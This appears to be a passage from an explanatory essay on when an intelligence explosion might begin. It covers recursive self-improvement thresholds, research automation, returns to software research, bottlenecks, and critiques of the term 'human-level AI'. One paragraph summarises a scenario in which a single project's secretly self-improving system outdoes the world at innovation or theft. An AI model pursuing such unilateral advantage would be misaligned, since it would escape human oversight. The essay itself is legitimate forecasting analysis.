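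Replacing intelligence with a single capacity answers one objection to his comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, pointed out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer, so the example provides little evidence about intelligence. It could still provide evidence about design ability, but Thorstad doubted that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that the machines Turing designed had any design ability at all. The case for a self-amplifying *G* therefore needs other evidence.

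The definition of *G* does not mention human level, so Chalmers allowed that the recursion could begin below it. As a theoretical example, he gave the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described but nobody had built. Evolution might count as an indirect example, since less intelligent animals have given rise to more intelligent ones, but Chalmers meant a more direct kind of creation.

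### How little ability might be enough

Good's explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this condition sufficient but "far more than necessary". His main evidence was natural selection, which has no foresight and cannot write a computer science paper, yet produced humans by acting on mutation and recombination. In principle, a very simple process can produce a human-level design if it tries enough alternatives.

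The difficulty is the number of alternatives. Yudkowsky cited an estimate of between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms, and thought the true figure could be almost arbitrarily higher if life rarely leads to intelligence. Programmers have written evolutionary algorithms that are much faster than the simplest kind and can design a good radio antenna, but in 2013 he thought that designing anything like a spider's brain was far beyond them.

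Human engineers try far fewer designs than natural selection does, but choose them much better. They have built wheeled vehicles that outrun cheetahs and rockets that outfly falcons, in far less time than evolution took. But by 2013 they had worked on AI for about sixty years without starting an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought that a system somewhere between these extremes might start one. It could be less intelligent than a computer scientist but try many more improvements, and choose them more efficiently than natural selection. It would also be able to use each improvement immediately to search for the next. Natural selection could not do this, so the intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in planning the genetic changes that led to *Homo sapiens*.

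New programs constantly reach combinations of intelligence and number of designs tried that no earlier program has matched, but none has set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky concluded that the chance of the next such program doing so is well under 50%, but that the chance of some program doing so in the coming decades is much higher. He suggested estimating these chances with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures in a row. If 50 programs have not started an explosion, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 52, or about 2%, but the chance that at least one of the next 50 will is 50 in 101, or nearly half. These figures depend entirely on which programs the forecaster counts as trials, so they are a poor basis for predicting a date.

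He also described a world in which the threshold is much higher. A mouse would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, does not cause an explosion when its owner repeatedly runs it on itself. If AI is like this, no affordable machine can contribute much until it can do computer science as well as people do, and human researchers will have to make the improvements until then.

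In the discussion below *Superintelligence 6*, one participant expected the first good optimiser of algorithms to be a specialised program that could work on its own code without understanding the physical world. That would put the threshold far below general human ability. A compiler is a useful test of this argument because it also works on code without understanding the world, and the gains from running it on itself soon run out. A self-improving program has to find new kinds of improvement, which may take much of what a human researcher knows.

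Yudkowsky set an upper limit on the threshold by imagining an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that could pursue computer science further, and along more lines at once, than any earlier designers. He argued that if this machine could not build something better than itself, people could not either. He guessed that the true threshold is well below this level but well above that of an improved compiler. He stressed that the guess came mostly from ignorance, because if the answer could lie anywhere in a wide range and nothing indicates where, it is unlikely to be near either end.

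Even the machine at the top of Yudkowsky's range falls short of Good's definition, because it could be superb at computer science and still poor at manipulating people. Yudkowsky also thought the ability needed to start an explosion would depend on how careful the developers were. A project that required its AI to prove that each change it made to itself was correct would need an AI with more ability in computer science before letting it begin, so a reckless project could start an explosion with a less capable machine.

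### When AI does most of the work

One machine as good as a human AI researcher would barely change the pace of research, because thousands of people already do that work. The point Bostrom calls the crossover comes only when a system does most of the work of improving itself.

*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary technology project is from crossover. Suppose Google's employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching the internet, or about 0.5% of their working time. Making the search engine 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. To reach crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its employees use. If its products organised their thoughts, planned their meals and drove their cars, a 10% improvement in all these products might make the employees almost 10% more productive.

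The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that writes code. Suppose researchers spend half their day programming and the system makes programming twice as fast. They save a quarter of the day, so research goes a third faster. This is more than 600 times the effect of the faster search engine, but people still do most of the work. Robin Hanson has asked why the argument for an explosion would not apply to every tool that helps people make better tools. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed using computers to create a rapidly self-improving set of tools. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without an explosion, perhaps because people have always had to do a large part of the work.

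A forecaster also has to decide whether to look for crossover in a single AI system or in AI systems as a group. Yudkowsky described two extremes. In one, a single project finds a basic improvement, keeps it secret and pulls ahead of everyone else by improving its own system. In the other, many AI systems trade their discoveries, and each gets nearly all its improvements from the others. No single system in the second case ever reaches crossover, although AI systems as a group could be doing almost all the research. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first, but he said he took the second more seriously because sharing ideas had made open-source chess programs improve faster. The date of an intelligence explosion depends more on the share of research that AI systems do as a group than on the share that any one system does for itself.

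*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, uses separate milestones for programming and for research as a whole. A *superhuman coder* can do all the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the same for all the mental work in AI research, including choosing experiments, and a *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at that work than the best human. The group's later forecasting model begins with an *automated coder*, which could replace a leading AI project's entire programming staff. People would still decide which experiments to run after this milestone, and they could slow the project down if they couldn't think of useful programming tasks as fast as the AI finished them.

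*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, puts the threshold at the point where AI supplies as much research labour as all human researchers together. It measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The paper estimates that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. These two trends together would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

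This difference in growth is why parity would matter so much. At parity, people and machines each contribute one unit of effort, for a total of two. A year later, people would contribute about 1.04 and machines 25, so the total would have grown 13-fold. According to the paper, this estimate is conservative because it assumes that developers use all their progress to run more AI researchers and none to make them smarter. The paper also notes that in some fields the most productive human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, despite modest differences in brain size and education.

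Growth this fast would also make the exact threshold matter less. At 25-fold a year, AI effort would go from 1% of human effort to 100% in about 17 months (log 100 / log 25 = 1.43 years). By contrast, Solomonoff expected it to take ten years to go from one machine researcher to a community of them.

The calculation assumes that both trends will continue to parity and beyond, and that research labour is interchangeable. Millions of AI systems might do the equivalent of a million years of reading and programming but help little in choosing which problems to study. A count of equivalent researchers can therefore reach parity before AI systems can replace the people whose work progress depends on.

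### Whether the loop sustains itself

Machines that do all the research could still improve more and more slowly. Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they stopped the reaction.

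The speed of the reaction depended on when the neutrons were released as well as on *k*. A small fraction came from decay products after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, better software can contribute to research soon after someone writes it, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. The comparison shows why a self-sustaining loop could be either slow or very fast, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence that intelligence behaves like uranium.

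In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought used a more direct measure for software, which they called *r*. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a fixed set of computers, and let *R* be all the research that anyone has done on it so far. With suitable units,

$$S = R^{\,r}$$

Doubling the total amount of research makes the software four times as good if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if *r* is 0.5.

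Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of computers stays the same. Research then proceeds at a rate proportional to *S*, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a year. For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The software doing that research is twice as fast, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

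$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r \,-\, 1}$$

If *r* is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | about 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
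| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When *r* is 2, infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months, so the equation must fail at some point, just as the 1996 arithmetic must fail before it reaches infinity. When *r* is below 1, AI can take over every research job and still not cause an explosion. Research might become much faster when machines first replaced people, but it would slow down from then on.

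Small errors in *r* have large effects. The same improvement takes 25 years if *r* is 0.8, with progress slowing down, but about six years if *r* is 1.2, with progress speeding up. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models, and the lack of strong evidence is the main reason experts disagree so much. Much of this work uses the Jones model, an economic model of how spending on research turns into results, whose crucial number is the returns to research.

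The data could overstate *r*. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and its computing power over the same two years, and its software becomes four times as good. If an economist attributes the whole gain to the staff, *r* appears to be about 2. If the extra computers were responsible for half the doublings, the return to the researchers' work was only about 1. That return is the figure that matters for an explosion in software alone, which would have to happen with roughly the same number of computers. Economists cannot calculate it from past data on companies that expanded both together. An experiment could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

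### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad's main criticism of the singularity hypothesis was that it predicted extraordinary growth without equally strong evidence. He was willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence, but he doubted the growth predicted after that point. In a model he took from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity after 18. He compared such projections with a 1960 model of world population, which predicted an infinite number of people by 2026 because the population had grown so fast. In 2019, the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

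Thorstad's case against fast growth begins with the claim that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first, like people who fish in a pond without putting anything back. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced over 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argued that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain and not from the researchers.

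Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, as the example of chips shows. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. If total research grew at about the same rate as yearly effort, each doubling of research led to roughly five doublings in the number of transistors, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. Research productivity fell steeply even though returns were several times higher than the level at which a loop begins to accelerate. The chip industry had to hire more researchers because doubling the number of transistors did not double the speed of the people doing the research. If AI does AI research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce.

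The calculation gives no information about the value of *r* for software, and chip research also depended on new factories and equipment. A high value also may not last. Suppose *r* is 2 for the first five doublings and then falls well below 1. The software would become 32 times better in under three years, and then progress would slow. Whether to call this a singularity depends on the endpoint. Thorstad made a similar point. He accepted that falling research productivity might not prevent an advance some way beyond present knowledge, but argued that its effect would add up over the many cycles needed for a gain of several orders of magnitude.

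Supporters of the hypothesis have offered several replies. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thought a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together still have some of the effects of an explosion. Yudkowsky appealed to human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns the returns to natural selection, which may be quite different from the returns to engineering.

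Thorstad's next objection was that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. He cited the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who observed that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. In AI research, the part that doesn't speed up could be the wait for an experiment to finish. A laboratory with a thousand AI researchers for every computer that can run an experiment would have many ideas waiting to be tested.

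The model of *r* can include this effect. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computers speeds up research by only 41% (a factor of √2). Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. With an *r* of 2, this factor is exactly 1, so the doublings that took 12, 8.5 and 6 months now take 12 months each. Software still improves exponentially, but at a constant rate. Under this assumption, an explosion needs an *r* above 2 instead of above 1.

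Researchers could try to avoid the bottleneck by designing smaller experiments or thinking harder about which ones to run. Yudkowsky made the more general point that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, can look for ways around an obstacle. This makes a fixed speed limit less likely, but it does not show that the system will get around every obstacle in time. An explosion needs the pace of research to keep rising, so its proponents have to show that researchers will keep overcoming the remaining bottlenecks.

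Thorstad also pointed to physical limits. Chips need more energy as engineers pack more transistors into them, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Chalmers agreed that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but expected foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, over a decade, the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, and algorithms might become 1,000 times more efficient. The combined gain would be ten million-fold, or about fivefold a year, compared with at least tenfold a year when the paper appeared. Even this optimistic paper therefore projects slower growth from these inputs, not counting any effect from AI taking over the research.

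Thorstad's last objection was that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. He added that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would believe.

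The strength of this objection depends on the units. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. Linear progress on that scale is therefore exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, an example of the rescaling problem that Chalmers admitted. The argument from AI research avoids part of this problem because it only requires measuring how much faster research goes when the software improves. But it also requires a given improvement in software to produce a corresponding gain in research, and Thorstad's examples are a reason to check this rather than assume it.

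### Measuring how much research AI does

A forecaster who puts the threshold at AI research needs to know how much of it AI already does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. Their report for the research organisation RAND proposes two events that should make planners reconsider long forecasts. One is that AI systems become able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own. The other is that AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. (The report is itself an example of partly automated research, since language models did most of the drafting while people directed, checked and revised it.)

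The report uses the 50% figure as a signal to revise a forecast and does not claim that an explosion starts there. Aghion's arithmetic shows why one might not. If AI does half the work instantly and at no cost, and people do the other half at their old pace, research goes at most twice as fast. The limit is ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, which could also be the hardest part. Going from 40% to 50% raises the limit from 1.7 to 2, while going from 89% to 99% raises it from 9 to 100.

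These limits apply only if the percentage refers to the time people would have needed to do the work, and other measures can be misleading. Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, and programming used to take 30% of its researchers' time. AI has then automated at most 27% of their work, so research can go at most 1.4 times as fast. AI's share of experiments can also rise greatly without saving researchers any time, if it runs ten thousand minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

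Measuring the acceleration itself would avoid these problems, but it requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. As with *r*, it also requires separating AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computers. A single fast year would not show a self-sustaining loop, since replacing people with faster machines can greatly speed up research even when *r* is below 1. The evidence for an explosion would be successive improvements that came faster and faster while the number of people and computers stayed about the same.

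AI companies are in the best position to collect this evidence because they know how their staff spend their time and what each experiment costs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the companies develop standard ways to measure automation, but expect individual companies to hesitate for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. Without the companies' data, outsiders would have to infer the amount of automation from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues consider far less reliable.

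## The view that no human-level threshold marks the start

Some writers would have forecasters stop asking whether a machine is as intelligent as a person. They may expect AI to transform the world, but they doubt that a machine's abilities will ever be at a level that deserves to be called "human", so they don't expect an intelligence explosion to start there. They have proposed other measures, such as the share of human work that machines take over or the size of AI's effect on the world. A laboratory can also measure how much of its research AI does without deciding whether any machine is as intelligent as a person.

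### Skills that reach human level at different times

Grace argued that by the time a machine matches people at every skill, it will be far better than them at most skills. AI Impacts (2014) adds that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine strictly fits the description.

An invented example shows how far apart the possible dates can be. Suppose forecasters score a machine on five skills, where a competent person scores 1. In year 0, the machine equals people at arithmetic and is below them at the other four skills. Its scores for arithmetic and factual recall double every two years, and its scores for the other three double every four years.

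| Skill | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Factual recall | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Programming | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Running a long project | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Choosing research questions | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Ordinary average | 0.29 | 1.09 | 4.2 | 16.4 | 257 |
| Geometric average | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1 | 2.6 | 18 |

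The machine reaches human level in year 0 if the term means that its strongest skill has reached 1, and in year 20 if it means that its weakest skill has. By year 20, the machine does arithmetic a thousand times as well as a person. The ordinary average of its skills reaches 1 just before year 4, but arithmetic accounts for most of it. In year 4, the other four skills average only 0.36, and the machine chooses research questions a sixteenth as well as a person does.

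The date when the average reaches 1 also depends on which kind of average the forecaster uses. The geometric average is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, which keeps one huge score from hiding four small ones. It reaches 1 in year 8, about four years after the ordinary average.

The choice of units also affects when the average reaches 1, even though the machine is the same. The table suits a measure such as sums per hour, on which a machine can beat people a thousandfold. If the forecaster instead scores arithmetic by the proportion of correct answers, and people get 95% right, even a perfect machine scores only 1.05. The ordinary average then does not reach 1 until after year 7.

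An intelligence explosion need not start on any of these dates. If AI research requires all five skills, machines cannot take it over until year 20. But research could speed up greatly by year 16 if people can keep choosing the questions while machines do everything else. To choose between these dates, a forecaster needs to know which skills research depends on, and an average does not include that information.

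The example also assumes that each skill improves independently. Training a language model on more text tends to improve many skills at once, which would bring the dates closer together. Faster progress would do the same. If every score in the table doubled every year, the first and last dates would be only five years apart, so a dispute about the definition would matter much less.

AI Impacts considered a looser meaning, in which a machine is human-level if it is competitive with a person overall, with some superhuman talents and some missing skills, but found this hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope could count as superhuman if judged by price. A machine can be worth as much as an employee and still be unable to act on its own or put people out of work.

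### Proposals to drop the term

*Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, replaces a single human level with a separate ranking for each domain. A machine is *par-human* if it sometimes beats people and sometimes loses to them, and *superhuman* if it always wins. It is *efficient* if human advice can no longer improve its performance, and *optimal* if no better performance is possible.

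A machine does not have to pass through these stages in order. People learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly with a little practice, so an optimal player is not superhuman. In a complicated domain, a machine could be far above human level and astonish the best human experts, but not yet be efficient because it still makes occasional mistakes that they would notice.

Arbital rejects the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests that a machine would have a human balance of abilities, for example by being about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. The entry also separates how general a machine is from how good it is. Humans are the only known species with their kind of general intelligence, so it has been seen only at human strength, but a machine might have a weaker version. Such a machine could have the broad awareness of the world that comes with generality before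 it performed as well as people overall.

Arbital's other reason is that the phrase "human-level" tends to derail discussions, because somebody objects that AI won't have a human balance of abilities. *Simon Möller's Shortform* proposed removing "human-level" from "human-level AGI" on similar grounds, since it encourages people to expect a system that is "somewhat like a human".

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI abilities are uneven. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, from August, describes impressive progress but also models that struggle with complicated real-world work. Attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February, says that ordinary tests can miss the gap because researchers choose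 tidy tasks with definite answers, which they can run quickly and score automatically. An average of benchmark scores is therefore likely to leave out some of a machine's weakest skills.

### Humans are not general intelligences

People's abilities are uneven as well. The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured them as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He compared advancing computers to a flood that covered the lowlands first. In this picture, computers improve evenly across tasks, while human abilities vary because evolution made people strong at whatever mattered for survival and left them weak at much else.

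The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, drew a stronger conclusion from this unevenness. He argued that an AI that matched people exactly would share their limitations, which nobody who wants a generally intelligent machine is asking for. In his example, a company invites the public to try its new human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. Its makers explain that most people would fail too.

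Yampolskiy called an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general intelligences if a machine can learn even one task that no person can. His examples of such tasks include recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting someone's age and smoking habits from a picture of the retina.

He also borrowed a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres leaving each eye and inserts a device that shuffles their signals into a fixed but random order. LeCun argued that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the connections in the visual cortex are mostly local. A learning program that assumed nothing about which signals belong together would do equally well with the original or the shuffled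 order.

Yampolskiy suggested testing whether a task is beyond any human's ability to learn by estimating how long the learning would take at human speed and comparing it with a generous lifespan of 120 years. For example, a person who studied one example per second without sleeping would need about 317 years to study ten billion examples. This test shows only that people are too slow, and Chalmers did not think that extra speed alone made a machine more intelligent. LeCun's example is better evidence of a difference in kind.

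The examples also depend on comparing AI with people who don't have computers. Human researchers wrote the programs that read retinas and recover passwords, so a person with a computer can do both. Yampolskiy said that even people with simple calculators could not match such programs, but a calculator is a much weaker tool than a machine-learning system. If the baseline includes any software that people can build, fewer of his tasks are beyond human ability.

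He concluded that human-level AI is at most equal to AGI, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence. From this he inferred that the takeoff must be fast, but that follows from his definition alone. A machine that can learn everything learnable is already superintelligent, so no time passes between his AGI and superintelligence. His definition doesn't settle how long it would take to get from human-level AI to AGI, which is the interval forecasters argue about.

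Yampolskiy's distinction exposes a problem with published dates for AGI. Many forecasters use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, but an intelligence explosion might be nearly over before any machine reached AGI in his sense. He also remarked that AI could be dangerous without being general if it surpassed people in a few strategic domains. For an intelligence explosion, AI research could be one of those domains.

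### The share of work that machines do

Hanson would rather watch the economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he recommended tracking how much of the work in each job machines do. He used O*NET, a database that divides US employment into about 800 kinds of job. People had rated each job from one to five for how automated it was, at various times over twenty years.

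*Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) analysed 1,505 of these ratings, covering 832 kinds of job between 1999 and 2019. Twenty-five features of the jobs together predicted about 55% of the variation in automation. Pay, employment and two expert measures of how vulnerable a job was to automation predicted only about 15%. The most predictive features made sense in terms of older kinds of machinery, and they did not change over the period.

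This was evidence against the claim, common at the time, that deep learning had already begun an automation revolution. *No Recent Automation Revolution* explains that a new kind of automation should change both the pace of automation and the kinds of jobs that machines take over. Scholl and Hanson saw no such change. In the interview, Hanson added that when a job became more automated, the number of people doing it and their wages hardly changed.

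The data end in 2019, before large language models came into wide use, so they provide no evidence about the systems of 2026. The method could still detect a revolution if someone continued the series. For instance, the ratings for programmers and paralegals might start to rise faster than the old job features predict. Hanson acknowledged that the ratings do not separate AI from other machinery, and that most automation has nothing to do with AI research.

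His measure handles uneven ability well. A machine that is superb at arithmetic but hopeless at cleaning replaces human calculators but not cleaners, and the index reflects this. But the index can also rise for reasons unrelated to intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a guide to the first chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that almost everyone used to work in farming. Tractors and harvesters would therefore have passed a test of whether machines have replaced most workers long ago.

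According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022), Nilsson held that human-level AI could do most paid work. But machines that do most paid work aren't necessarily human-level AI, since they may have taken it over one narrow task at a time.

Counts of jobs can also understate what machines can do, so a forecaster who looked only at unemployment could miss advances in AI. According to *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, employment need not fall if AI automates 99% of tasks, because people could specialise in the remaining 1%. *What will remain for people to do* considers machines that are more productive than people at everything. People could still have paid work where their disadvantage was smallest, where customers preferred a human, or where a decision called for human moral judgement. Ratings of how automated each task is, like the ones Hanson used, avoid much of this problem.

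Like Nilsson's test, Hanson's index gives AI research no extra weight. If one worker in a thousand does that research, automating all of it would raise the share of automated jobs by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the index could miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Gradual change across many projects

Hanson would disagree that the index might miss the event in this way, because he does not expect AI research to race ahead of the rest of the economy in one place. He calls that scenario a "local" intelligence explosion. It is Yudkowsky's case, in which a single project keeps its discovery secret and pulls ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a version from Hanson's book in which, within days to months, the project's system is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought this resembled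 the plot of a super-villain comic book.

His case rests on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in large jumps. He said most of it consists of many small improvements, with an occasional big one. Locomotive speed records, for instance, have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. In academic research, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field.

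Hanson expected AI to be similar because he thought intelligence consists of many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he found that a system's overall design mattered less than the work people put into its details. A design that made a system 10% better would give its inventors a modest lead, while a hundredfold improvement could give them an overwhelming one. Hanson said researchers could settle how much design matters relative to effort by building systems that vary in both and comparing the results.

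Lumpiness also affects how a forecaster should spread probability over dates. Suppose AI will take 200 years to arrive on average. If it requires a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is about 1 in 200. If it instead requires 100 steps in a row, each taking two years on average, the mean is still 200 years, but the standard deviation falls from 200 years to 20, and arrival next year is practically impossible. Hanson drew a similar contrast, and said that with gradual progress the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than expected.

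In 2019, he thought AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then has been much faster than that estimate assumed. The arithmetic of small steps still applies, but the total time depends on how long each step takes. If AI speeds up the research, the same hundred steps could go by quickly.

Hanson's account of human evolution also weakens the case for gradualism. He accepts the theory that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that small improvements in observation, imitation and speech carried our ancestors past a threshold where they could accumulate inventions across generations and outcompete other primates. Small steps in ability therefore led to a large change in the rate of progress. Hanson can reply that this change spread through a whole species and did not give one individual control of the world, the part of the explosion story he disputes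 most.

The point does not rule out an intelligence explosion across the whole AI industry, in which thousands of projects improve one another's systems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which criticises a different argument that Hanson based on past economic growth, argues that people should predict what a thing will do from its causes, not from a trend. By that standard, the statistics on locomotives are relevant only if people keep designing AI systems, as they did locomotives.

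### Defining AI by its effect

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined the kind of AI that Open Philanthropy cared about in terms of its effect on the world. He called it *transformative AI*, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, he also listed three more specific descriptions, and AI that meets any one of them counts as transformative.

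- AI can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- AI can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or over half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main cause of the transition.

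Later writers proposed narrower versions. AISafety.info describes AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's "virtual professional" as a program that can do most remote jobs. It also describes Karnofsky's later PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which he thought could have explosive effects without being AGI.

The definition by effect avoids the problem of uneven skills. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it failed at most other human jobs. Nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious or as intelligent as a person. The reference to 2016 also answers the objection about tractors, since replacing the farm workers of earlier centuries doesn't count.

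The drawback is that nobody can confirm that a system meets the rough definition until the transition is well under way. Suppose a company builds the decisive system in 2034 and the economy changes beyond recognition by 2045. The system would have been transformative from the start, but people in 2034 could only have guessed this. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10%. In this example, someone judging that forecast in 2036 might wrongly conclude that transformative AI had not arrived. Karnofsky's test of whether AI could do most jobs would give an earlier answer, because it concerns what machines can do, not whether employers have adopted them.

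Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps partly because so many others were talking about a "fourth industrial revolution" and meant something different.

Transformative AI and an intelligence explosion also need not coincide. A surveillance system could transform politics without helping anyone design better AI. An explosion in software could begin inside one company before it had any effect on the wider economy. The date of transformative AI might therefore fall well before or well after the start of an explosion, though it may be the better date to forecast for someone mainly concerned with AI's effect on society.

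### Why a human baseline is still useful

Karnofsky's specific descriptions still refer to human scientists, jobs and costs, and other replacements for "human-level" also use people as a reference point. AISafety.info describes a scheme by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that rates systems by how long their tasks take a person. A "1-second AGI" can do most things that take a person a second, and a "1-month AGI" can do things like developing a new app. The scheme has no single human level, but its unit is still human time. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* accepts that AI will be far above people at some skills and below them at others, but argues that people still need names for the levels at which AI's effects on society change.

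Forecasters of the singularity have a more specific reason to keep a human baseline. The rate of AI progress currently depends on how many human researchers there are, how able they are and how fast they work. An intelligence explosion begins when human effort no longer limits that rate. To predict when this will happen, forecasters have to compare the contributions of people and machines to research. This comparison does not require machines to have the same balance of skills as humans, so most of the objections to "human-level" do not apply to it. Arbital's own rankings compare an AI with its human programmers or operators.

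Even this comparison can give more than one date. Suppose a laboratory's researchers working alone would make four useful improvements a year, its AI systems working alone would make six, and the two together make twelve. The AI systems alone would outproduce the researchers alone, but the laboratory would lose half its output if the researchers left. Karnofsky allowed for this when he wrote that human scientists might add a lot to systems that could do the research unaided. Human help stops adding anything only at Arbital's "efficient" level, which could come years after machines first did more than half of the work.

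The choice of threshold matters little if AI's contribution to research grows as fast as Forethought projected. But if that contribution doubled only every four years, it would take about 27 years to rise from 1% to 100% of human research effort, and a single starting date would mean very little.

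## The view that human-level AI already exists

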